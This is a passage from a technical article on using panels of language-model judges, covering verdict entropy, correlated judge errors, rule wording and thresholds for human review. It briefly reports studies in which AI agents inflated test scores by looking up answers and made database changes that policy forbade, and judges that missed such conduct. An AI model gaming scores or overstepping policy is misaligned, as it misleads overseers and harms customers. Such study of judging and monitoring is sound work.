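Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, each w is the weight the judge gives that attribute, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose answer A is more insightful (d = 1), answer B is more specific (d = −1), and b is 0. A judge with a weight of 1.5 on insight and 1 on specificity has a 62% probability of picking A. For a judge with these weights swapped, the probability is 38%.

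The fitted weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. Estimates from two halves of the same judge's data had a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986, whereas the average correlation between different judges' weights was 0.609. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights describe a judge's choices and may not match how the model makes them.

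Judges split only partly because they weigh attributes differently. When two judges agreed on every attribute that could be compared, and there were at least 20, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Agreement on attributes is high on average but weak on some of the most important ones. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in 64.2% of comparisons and on the correctness of the final answer in 66.0%, and an outside check can settle disputes about either.

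An evaluator can learn more about a split between judges by also collecting a separate verdict on each of a few attributes, with the answers shown in both orders. If the judges agree on the attributes, adding another judge will not resolve the split, because someone has to decide how much each attribute should count. Cao and colleagues fitted these weights to reference labels without changing the attribute verdicts, and the judges' average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%.

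### Strict and lenient judges

Judges may look for the same fault but need different amounts of evidence before they report it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents cheat when they run machine-learning experiments. The agents could inflate a public test score, and two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read the record of each run to decide whether the agent had done so. Nothing in the tasks rewarded an agent for fooling the judges.

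The judges agreed on 93.6% of the 1,258 runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.872, though results differed by task. With two judges, the average entropy is the share of runs on which they disagreed.

| Task | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by GPT | Kappa | Average verdict entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | 339 of 418 | 351 of 418 | 0.887 | 0.033 bits |
| Near-duplicates | 301 of 420 | 308 of 420 | 0.941 | 0.024 bits |
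| No signal | 49 of 420 | 88 of 420 | 0.521 | 0.136 bits |

In the entity-overlap and near-duplicate tasks, an agent could cheat by looking up test answers from matching rows in the training data. The no-signal task used random inputs and coin-flip labels, so an honest agent could beat 50% only by luck. The smallest public test sets had 20 rows, and guessing gets at least 13 of 20 right about 13% of the time. A judge therefore has to decide how high a score must be to make luck implausible. Prasad and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the judges' "different noise thresholds".

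The direction of the disagreements supports this. Both judges flagged 41 of the no-signal runs. GPT-5.4 alone flagged another 47, while Claude alone flagged only 8. If the judges were equally strict but erratic, those last two counts would be about equal. An evaluator can make this comparison from existing verdicts by counting, over many outputs, how often each judge dissents and in which direction.

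Graded scores can reveal that one judge is stricter than another, as they did for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Incident-Arena*. Moving one judge's cut-off would then remove much of the entropy, but it would not show which judge's cut-off was right. Prasad and colleagues collected human labels, focusing on difficult runs, but only 25 could be compared with both judges. The judges disagreed on two of those, and each agreed with the human on one.

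### Noise within one judge

A judge may also disagree with itself. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on identical prompts with identical settings. One task was to compare pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, and return A, B or tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. A panel of three copies of Qwen3-32B, given the same text, would therefore have split on the other 38.7%.

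Haldar and Hockenmaier measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 on MT-Bench and from 0.33 to 0.79 on SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. Llama 3.1, the oldest of the three models, scored lowest on both. Current judges may well be more consistent. An evaluator can check by repeating a sample of prompts and separating each judge's own inconsistency from the disagreement between judges.

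If the noise is large, the evaluator can reduce it by running each judge several times and taking the majority verdict before calculating the panel's entropy. On SummaC, majority voting also raised Qwen3's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) from 79.4% to 80.6%. Turning off random sampling, which hides the noise instead of averaging it out, gave 79.2%.

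Noise in a judge's verdicts overlaps with ambiguity in the items. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, small changes to the prompt altered classifications more often on texts the human coders disagreed on. If a judge changes its verdict on only a few items, those items are probably borderline. A judge that changes its verdict on all kinds of items is unreliable, and its votes add entropy to good and bad answers alike.

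### The wording and scope of the rules

Judges often grade an output against written rules, and when a rule is vague, they can disagree even about a clear output. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave five judges 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. The judges checked each rule against 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. At least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in over 85% for the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". That rule is hard to apply to an answer about spreadsheet formulas, for example, because such an answer doesn't indicate any desire.

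He and colleagues then reworded five rules to see how much of the entropy came from the wording. They prompted one model to read each rule in 12 different ways, some narrow and some broad, and calculated the Shannon entropy of the 12 verdicts. When one rule was worded "minimize overall threats to humanity", the average entropy over 5,000 conversations was 0.413. It fell to 0.033 when they changed the wording to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". The conversations and the judge were the same in both tests, so the wording caused the difference. All 12 verdicts came from one model, though, and the drop might be smaller on a panel of different models.

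Rewriting a rule can also lower entropy by weakening the requirement. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revised version required only that they not "promote or condone" them. The spreadsheet answer clearly satisfies the revision but fails a literal reading of the original. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But lower entropy shows only that the judges apply the new rule more consistently, which may no longer be the rule the evaluator wanted.

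A judge's verdicts can also depend on how many rules are in its prompt. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations, using a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave. Each judge checked every rule in a separate call and also checked all 57 in one call. With all the rules in one call, verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount on 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, depending on the judge, and almost all of these changes were towards leniency.

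In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot suggests trying it for a few weeks. Given only the rule against regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the chatbot had broken it, but given all 57 rules, it found no violations.

Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, so the separate calls and the joint call should give the same overall verdict. They conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and in 40–80% when it had 57. Some of that increase arises because more separate calls create more chances for error. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 2% of its separate calls, two calls would produce at least one false report in 4% of conversations, and 57 calls in 68%. The changes on individual rules do not accumulate this way, so they are better evidence that the judges became more lenient.

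Leniency does not always raise a panel's entropy. If five judges become more lenient together, they may pass the melatonin answer unanimously. The panel splits if some judges change more than others, or if the evaluator gives some of them one rule and others the full list. Comparing separate calls with a joint call reveals the effect, but takes 57 extra calls per judge for each output. Telling the judges to go through the rules one by one takes fewer calls but is unreliable, as it made three of the six judges more consistent and two less consistent.

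A stricter verdict is not always better. Liao and colleagues describe a chatbot that tells a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B classed this as encouraging illegal behaviour when given only the relevant rule, and as encouraging safe behaviour when given the full set. Courts also interpret a law in light of related laws, but they have stated principles for doing so. Liao and colleagues then used a program to rewrite the rules to lower verdict entropy, and the two best versions both added explicit priorities and exemptions. Gemma-4-31B, the judge in that test, became consistent on 17.8% of new conversations with one version and 21.4% with the other, and became inconsistent on about 4%.

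### When disagreement is worth keeping

Work of any quality can produce high entropy. Judges can split on an excellent answer because they weigh brevity and detail differently, or on a poor one because only the strict judges fail it. Some outputs cannot be classified under the rules as written. In one of the 14 political science tasks, on emotive rhetoric, the three human coders had an alpha of −0.022, slightly worse than chance. Split verdicts on such texts are not mistakes that better judges would correct, because the category itself needs a better definition.

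Sometimes disagreement is what an evaluator wants to measure. If the question is whether a chatbot's jokes offend people, and 40% of raters find a joke offensive, a majority verdict of "not offensive" hides that result. Guerdan and colleagues argue for comparing judges with the full distribution of human ratings when more than one rating is defensible. Lawmakers sometimes leave a rule open on purpose, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so that it can adapt to cases they did not foresee. Nakamura and colleagues warn that putting every unclear text in one category can raise agreement while making the measurement less valid.

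This is a good argument for keeping the spread of human opinion, but it applies less directly to a panel of models. Two dissenting judges out of five do not represent 40% of the public, and they may just be stricter or noisier than the rest. Nakamura and colleagues therefore treat disagreement between models as an imperfect sign of ambiguity and have people check it on a random sample.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what share of 1,000 outputs pass, and marks 150 as ambiguous because their verdicts have high entropy. Reviewers check 100 of the 1,000 at random and find five wrongly marked as ambiguous and one ambiguous output left unmarked, a net excess of four. Each reviewed output represents ten, so the estimated number of ambiguous outputs falls by 40, to 110. The evaluator then calculates the pass rate twice, counting the ambiguous outputs first as failures and then as passes, and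 reports a range 11 percentage points wide.

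## How well entropy predicts a wrong verdict

Verdict entropy can help reviewers find likely mistakes if split panels are wrong more often than unanimous ones, even when nobody knows why a panel split. Testing this requires items whose correct verdict is known. Kohli used natural language inference, in which the judge labels whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. Nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets.

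On the main dataset, MNLI, the panel's majority verdict was correct for 72.0% of items. Accuracy depended heavily on how the nine votes fell.

| Votes | Verdict entropy | Items | Majority verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 0 bits | 319 | 90.9% |
| 8–1 | 0.503 bits | 178 | 78.7% |
| 7–2 | 0.764 bits | 132 | 62.9% |
| 6–3 | 0.918 bits | 144 | 64.6% |
| 7–1–1 | 0.987 bits | 27 | 74.1% |
| 5–4 | 0.991 bits | 116 | 46.6% |
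| Other three-way splits | 1.224–1.585 bits | 84 | about 48% |

Accuracy mostly fell as entropy rose, and five-to-four majorities were wrong more often than right. The exception was the 7–1–1 panels, which had higher entropy than the 6–3 panels but were right more often. This may be because seven judges still backed the winning label, but 27 items are too few to rule out chance.

The 681 split verdicts were correct 63.1% of the time. An evaluator who sent all of them to review would catch about 251 of the panel's 280 errors and miss the other 29, because all nine judges agreed on those. The reviewers would have to read more than two-thirds of the dataset, including 430 items the panel had judged correctly. Reviewing 681 items chosen at random would catch about 191 errors, so choosing them by entropy catches about 60 more.

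The correlation between entropy and correctness was −0.342. Squaring it gives 0.117, so entropy accounts for about 12% of the variation in whether the majority verdict was correct.

Panel entropy also rose with the entropy of the human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.301. A "wrong" verdict may therefore be reasonable, because when people disagree on an item, the most common label may have only narrowly beaten another reasonable one. All nine judges missed the correct label on 51 items, and 36 of these came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. On average, 35.3% of the human raters had chosen the panel's answer. Some of the errors that entropy predicts are thus defensible answers that a minority of people share, and a reviewer who looks at a split item may find a debatable question instead of a mistake.

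### Why unanimity is weak evidence

If nine judges erred independently and each was right 68% of the time, roughly the average in Kohli's panel, all nine would be right on about 31 items in 1,000 and would almost never all be wrong. All nine were actually right on 290 items and wrong on 51. Kohli estimates that about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong if the judges erred independently, but 9.1% were.

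Differences in difficulty could produce some of this agreement, because even judges who vote independently tend to agree on easy items and to be wrong together on hard ones. To allow for this, Kohli estimated each judge's error rates separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, then simulated independent votes at those rates. The simulated panels were right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of that shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten levels of difficulty instead of three.

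This test measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, so it does not detect items that are easy for people but hard for every model. The simulation counts these items as shared mistakes, which is reasonable when judging a panel because the judges are wrong together whatever the reason. The judges share one visible habit. Of the 51 items that every judge missed, the panel wrongly labeled 26 as contradictions, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels.

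The number of possible verdicts also matters. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that agreement can be high and wrong only if one particular wrong answer attracts the votes. If the wrong votes divide evenly between two answers, neither can get more than half. On 22 of Kohli's 51 items, the judges were all wrong but split between the two wrong labels, so the entropy was above 0 and a reviewer would have seen them. With accept-or-reject verdicts, there is only one wrong answer, so when all the judges are wrong they agree and the entropy is 0.

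Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured how often models all accept the same false claim. They took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and made them false by changing a number or a name in each. Three small open models then accepted or rejected the claims without reference material. When a number had been changed, all three accepted the same false claim 3.13 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For changed names, it was 18.13 times as often.

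The ratio can reach 18 only if the judges rarely err individually, so the larger ratio for false names does not mean that they fooled the panel more often. If three judges each miss half of the false claims, all three would miss one in eight by chance and could miss at most half together, so the ratio cannot exceed 4. The correlation between the judges' errors was slightly lower for names (0.368) than for numbers (0.402).

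When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference for each claim, the unanimous false acceptances disappeared. They do not claim to know why the references helped, but the result suggests that an evaluator could first test a panel on claims known to be false and, if its judges tend to miss the same ones, supply references for every claim the panel accepts. That would include claims accepted unanimously, which a reviewer who looks only at disagreements would never check.

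Shared instructions may also produce shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language-model judges on 84 items that a model called Decider had confidently graded wrong. The judges repeated Decider's error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. The wording of the criterion may point clearly to one answer while the human label departs from it. On five items about coherence, for example, all five models in the study chose the top level, and the label was one level lower. It is debatable whether the models or the label should count as wrong.

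### The effective number of votes

Kohli summarises the shared errors as an effective number of votes, using a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Score each judge 1 on an item if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose these scores have the same variance v for every judge, and the same correlation r for every pair of judges. The share of a panel of k judges that is wrong is the average of k such scores, and its variance is

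[k v + k(k − 1) r v] / k² = v [1 + (k − 1) r] / k

The first term comes from the judges' own variances, and the second from the k(k − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of r v. With m independent judges there is no second term, and the variance is v/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent judges that would vary as much as the real panel:

m = k / [1 + (k − 1) r]

Kohli's panel had nine judges (k = 9) with an average correlation r of 0.391, so the number of effective votes was m = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As more judges with the same correlation join, m approaches 1/r, or about 2.56. Five judges gave 1.96 effective votes on average, so the last four added only 0.22.

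The calculation assumes that all the correlations are equal. Those in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, but a second method that does not need this assumption gave 2.16. The figure describes only how much the share of wrong votes varies across a dataset. It does not imply that seven of the nine judges are useless or that two good ones would reach the same verdicts.

Entropy can help detect a mistake only when at least one judge avoids it, so the correlation between judges' errors limits its usefulness. If accept-or-reject judges always erred on the same outputs, every panel would be unanimous, and the entropy would be 0 whether the verdict was right or wrong.

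Kohli varied the set-up to see whether the correlation came from the prompt or the dataset.

| Condition | Effective votes | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, original prompt | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| MNLI, reworded prompt | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| MNLI, labels in reverse order | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| MNLI, more random sampling | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| MNLI, step-by-step reasoning | 1.94 | 69.2% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% |
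| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% |

SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two answers. Changing the prompt wording, label order or temperature (which controls how randomly a model samples its reply) made little difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and the panel less accurate. The panel was right far more often on RewardBench than on MNLI, but its errors were just as correlated.

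Choosing judges from different companies helped only a little. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

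Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data. It had 21 judge configurations, some of which shared a model family. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so a new prompt for an existing family added less than a new family. The formula gives about 2.6 effective votes for this panel. It still outperformed every individual judge, so a low effective number of votes does not by itself make a panel worse than its best member. In Kohli's study, the best judge roughly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets.

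More sophisticated weighting of the votes did little to fix the problem. The Dawid–Skene method, which assumes that errors are independent, was slightly less accurate than a simple majority on MNLI (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on AlphaNLI (89.5% against 88.7%).

Human raters shared fewer errors than the judges did. Ten crowd labels drawn for each item were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison somewhat favours the human raters, because the answer key came from the same crowd.

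In all four of Kohli's tasks, judges choose a label from a short list, and three of the tasks involve only a few sentences of text. Judges that grade long essays or code may share more mistakes or fewer. The models are also no longer current, so an evaluator should measure the correlation for the panel in use. Kohli's estimate became stable after about 200 to 300 labelled items.

### Ranking verdicts by risk

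Reviewers with limited time need the riskiest verdicts at the top of the list. The usual measure of such a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. A score that always ranks wrong verdicts higher has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5.

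Calculated from Kohli's MNLI counts, the AUROC is 0.65 when using only whether each panel was split and about 0.72 when using the full entropy. Ba and colleagues calculated the AUROC of vote entropy on five benchmarks. They compared vote entropy with predictive entropy, which uses the judges' probabilities instead of their votes, and with their own score, SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk).

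| Benchmark | Judges | Panel error rate | Vote entropy | Predictive entropy | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.632 |

On average, vote entropy beat chance on every benchmark, though only barely on LLMEval². Each test there used 40 items, about eight of which had wrong verdicts, and the result had a standard deviation of 0.086 between runs. Small panels also limit vote entropy, because five judges choosing between two answers can produce only three entropy values, which leaves many comparisons tied.

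Panel size cannot explain the gap between MMLU and Chatbot Arena, because both had 17 judges. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, while the correct answer in Chatbot Arena is whichever chatbot reply a person preferred. Some of those preferences are personal, and no calculation from the judges' votes can predict them. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers and found a median Cohen's kappa of only 0.217. Yet two of the judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the same order as the human votes did. Random disagreements would produce rankings like these, since they largely cancel out over thousands of votes.

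Ba and colleagues also report the error rate in the half of each benchmark with the lowest risk scores, because AUROC does not show how many errors remain after review. On MMLU, the error rate is 23.0% overall, 9.8% in the half with the lowest vote entropy, and 6.2% in the half with the lowest SCUR scores. On Chatbot Arena, the corresponding rates are 34.3%, 25.2% and 19.5%. Where to set the cut-off depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

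SCUR starts with a statistical model of how the judges usually respond. The model describes each judge's preference between two answers in terms of the panel's general preference on the item, how strongly that judge follows it, the judge's own leaning, and the conditions under which it saw the answers. For each judge, it predicts a probability from the other judges' responses. Three signals come out of this:

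- *Preference uncertainty* is the entropy of the average predicted probability. It is high when the panel as a whole does not clearly favour either answer.
- *Measurement cross-entropy* compares each judge's actual probability with its predicted one. It rises when a judge is unsure, or when it confidently prefers an answer that the other judges' responses do not support.
- *Perturbation sensitivity* is the change in probability that the model associates with swapping the order of the answers or changing the grading instructions. Only three of the five benchmarks had the data for it.

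Each signal is then converted to a percentile, written z, by comparing the item with a reference set that needs no correct answers. The three percentiles are combined as

SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

One LLMBar item had percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754. The product in the brackets is 0.159 × 0.222 × 0.246, or 0.0087, its cube root is about 0.206, and SCUR is 0.794. Because the formula multiplies these terms, one extreme signal can raise the whole score. On one Chatbot Arena item, the panel unanimously chose the answer the human had rejected. The vote entropy was 0 and the first two percentiles were unremarkable, at 0.652 and 0.482. But perturbation sensitivity was at the top of its range, so SCUR was 0.967 and the item would have gone to review.

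Ba and colleagues tested such cases by keeping only items on which at least 80% of the judges agreed. SCUR had the highest average AUROC on all five benchmarks, although the results for the two small ones were noisy. They also compared wrong and correct verdicts with the same pattern of votes, such as two four-to-one verdicts with the same dissenter. Vote entropy is the same within each group, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. SCUR averaged 0.693 and predictive entropy 0.610, so the judges' probabilities contain information about errors that their votes do not.

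Much of SCUR's advantage over vote entropy comes simply from using those probabilities. On MMLU and HaluEval, predictive entropy is within 0.007 of SCUR and takes far less work. On LLMBar and LLMEval², getting SCUR's extra information required each of five judges to grade every item under six conditions, which makes 30 judgments per item instead of five.

SCUR doesn't check verdicts against the truth either, since its model learns what the panel tends to prefer. If every judge is confident, agrees with the others and gives the same verdict under all six conditions, all three signals are low whether or not the verdict is right. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict when judges share a bias.

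### Agreement with people

Judges may share a standard that people do not. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five language-model judges scored each answer on three criteria. The researchers calculated the average correlation between the scores of two judges, of two people, and of a judge and a person.

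| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. An evaluator who saw only the judges' scores could not have detected that mismatch. On task quality, which asks whether an answer met checkable requirements, the judges agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with one another.

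More judges would help only up to a point, because averaging removes their individual quirks but leaves the standard they share. Mukherjee and colleagues express the match between two sets of scores as an angle, where 0° is a perfect correlation and 90° is none. They compared the judges and a third human rater with the average of two other human raters. On task quality, the third rater was at 56.4° and a typical judge at 60.7°, but the average of two judges was closer than the third rater, at 55.5°. On linguistic acceptability, even the average of all five judges was further away than the third rater, at 67.6° compared with 64.4°. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar judges would only reach 66.5°.

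Only one of the three criteria had checkable answers, so the evidence for a contrast between checkable and subjective grading is limited. The size of the contrast also varied widely by language. The correlation between judges exceeded the correlation between judges and people by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu. These figures are averages over many answers, so they do not identify the answers on which a unanimous panel would differ from people.

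Who supplies the labels also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two existing sets of human ratings. The judge's correlation with three experts was between 0.43 and 0.61, and with five crowdworkers between 0.03 and 0.07. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, but the experts predicted them no better than the judge did, so the two groups seem to have been rating different things. A panel's error rate or AUROC could therefore change substantially if a different group supplied the labels, without any change in the judges' votes or their entropy.

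### Agreement with oneself

Some evaluators ask one model several times instead of assembling a panel, and treat an answer as reliable if the model repeats it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this by having each model answer each exam question 50 times. The rank correlation between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its most common answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and exam.

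Low entropy was a poor guide to whether GPT-4.1's answers were right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, reaching that level of agreement in 62% of cases on the same questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a judge. In the tau2-bench benchmark, AI agents handled requests from simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the agent's actions and the final state of the company's database with an answer key. Im had GPT-4.1 mini read each of the 2,160 transcripts twice without the key and pass or fail the agent each time.

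The judge gave the same verdict both times for 98.2% of conversations, so the average entropy of its two verdicts was only 0.018 bits. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on 56.2% of them. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

The benchmark could have been at fault, so Im and a colleague labelled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 conversations, without seeing either score. After weighting these conversations to represent the full set, Im estimates that the benchmark matched the human labels 81.8% of the time and the judge 58.4%. The judge wrongly passed about 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. The benchmark also made mistakes, but the judge's leniency caused most of the gap.

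Eleven of the labelled conversations contained a database change that company policy did not allow. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that was not eligible for cancellation, and the agent politely cancelled it. The judge passed all 11. Im then gave complete transcripts to three models, still without the policy. GPT-4.1 mini passed 10 of the 11, GPT-4.1 passed 9, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6.

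Those counts imply that a panel of the three models would have unanimously passed between three and six of the 11 conversations, each with an entropy of 0. The models gave only eight failing verdicts in total, so at least three conversations would have passed unanimously even if no two models had caught the same one. Sol caught five, so at most six would have passed unanimously.

Adding the policy to the prompt led Sol to catch all 11, but Sol also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human raters considered correct in every respect. A simple program also caught all 11 but failed only two of the 55. It checked only whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent had made one. Someone must specify in advance which requests call for a change, and the program cannot tell whether a permitted change was the right one.

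## Choosing a threshold

An evaluator who uses verdict entropy to select outputs for human review has to set a minimum entropy. With accept-or-reject verdicts, that means deciding how many judges must dissent. Five judges can produce entropies of only 0, 0.722 or 0.971 bits, so thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 both select the outputs on which the judges split three to two. The evaluator could write this rule as "review if two judges dissent" without calculating entropy.

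### The same threshold on different panels

Entropy passes 0.8 bits once the minority exceeds 24.3% of the panel. A minority of one judge in three is above that share, but minorities of one in five and two in nine are below it. The table shows how a threshold of 0.8 bits affects panels of different sizes. Its last column assumes that each judge independently gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time.

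| Judges | Widest split that passes | Narrowest split under review | Outputs under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 2–1 (0.918 bits) | 48% |
| 5 | 4–1 (0.722 bits) | 3–2 (0.971 bits) | 26% |
| 7 | 6–1 (0.592 bits) | 5–2 (0.863 bits) | 42% |
| 9 | 7–2 (0.764 bits) | 6–3 (0.918 bits) | 26% |

Adding two judges to a panel of five would raise the share of outputs sent to review from 26% to 42%, and adding two more would bring it back to 26%, even though the judges' reliability stays the same. An output would also go to review if one of the four judges in a four-to-one majority refused to answer, because the entropy would rise to 0.811 bits. It is safer to write the rule as a number of dissenters for each panel size that occurs.

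With more than two categories, entropy no longer depends only on the number of dissenters. Nine judges who vote 7–2 have an entropy of 0.764 bits, and nine who vote 7–1–1 have 0.986. Both panels have two dissenters, but a threshold of 0.8 bits selects only the second. Normalising the entropy doesn't solve the problem. On a five-point scale, a normalised threshold of 0.8 equals 1.858 bits. Three judges can't reach that even if they all give different scores, and five judges reach it only if they use at least four of the five scores.

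Researchers who study human raters face the same difficulty. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) sorted software-engineering items by how far their raters agreed, and had to define agreement differently for each dataset. With three raters, high agreement meant identical scores. Nine raters almost never give identical scores, so high agreement meant that at least five matched the median. With six raters, the median often fell between two scores, so the paper used the gap between the highest and lowest scores instead.

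A count of dissenters also treats all judges alike. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, describes an early panel that kept a question only if all three judges approved it. Two judges approved 99% and 92% of the questions they saw, and the third approved 36%, so the third judge in effect decided alone. At those rates, the panel must have split on at least 63% of the questions. Reviewing every split would have meant reading most of the dataset because of one judge. *OpenTWBench* replaced the panel after testing ten candidate judges on questions with planted defects, such as a wrong answer key. Checking each judge's approval rate before setting a threshold would reveal such an imbalance with little effort.

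### Working to a review budget

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to rank the outputs by entropy and review as many as people have time to read, starting with the highest. In Kohli's study of nine judges, 200 of the 1,000 MNLI items had an entropy of 0.991 bits or more. Reviewing those 200 would catch about 106 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts, compared with 56 for 200 items chosen at random.

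A budget of 300 is more awkward. The next 27 items are the 7–1–1 panels, which leaves 73 reviews for 144 panels that split 6–3, all with the same entropy. Without a rule for ties, a program may take the first 73 in the file, which could all come from one topic. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which compares ways of ranking judges' verdicts for review at budgets of 1% to 20%, draws at random from the items tied at the boundary. With a random draw, the evaluator would expect to catch about 139 errors in total. The evaluator could also break ties with the judges' probabilities, since Ba and colleagues found that these help separate right from wrong verdicts among panels with the same votes.

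Unanimous outputs come last in the ranking, so a small review budget never reaches them, even when the verdicts are wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models that answer financial questions. With a budget of 20% of answers, ranking by the uncertainty visible in the models' output caught only 7–25% of the confident wrong answers, while random review would catch about 20%. Classifiers that use the models' internal activations caught 26–40%, but building one requires access to a model's internals. Spending part of the budget on a random sample of unanimous outputs requires no such access, and it gives an estimate of how often unanimous verdicts are wrong.

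The budget can also go toward more judges. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) argues that a judge's value depends on which judges have already voted. An accurate judge may add nothing if it repeats what the earlier votes showed, and a judge that is unreliable overall may still be useful for one kind of output.

A budget keeps the workload predictable but does not limit the number of errors that remain. If the judges become less accurate, people still read the same number of outputs, and more errors get through.

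### Weighing missed errors against needless reviews

A threshold can instead follow from costs. Let p be the probability that a panel's verdict is wrong, and suppose that a reviewer always corrects a wrong verdict. Reviewing the output then saves p times the cost of a missed error, on average, and is worthwhile if

p > cost of a review / cost of a missed error

Applied to the error rates in Kohli's data, this gives a different rule for each ratio of costs.

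| Cost of a missed error | Review if the error rate is above | Panels to review | Items to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reviews | 50% | 5–4 and three-way splits except 7–1–1 | 200 |
| 3 reviews | 33% | also 7–2 and 6–3 | 476 |
| 4 reviews | 25% | also 7–1–1 | 503 |
| 5 reviews | 20% | every split panel | 681 |
| 12 reviews | 8% | every panel | 1,000 |

No entropy threshold can reproduce the second row, because that row leaves out the 7–1–1 panels but includes the 6–3 and 7–2 panels, which have lower entropy. The exception involves only 27 items, so an evaluator might reasonably ignore it. The last row is more important. If missing an error is more than about 11 times as bad as doing one review, even unanimous verdicts are worth checking, because 9.1% of them were wrong.

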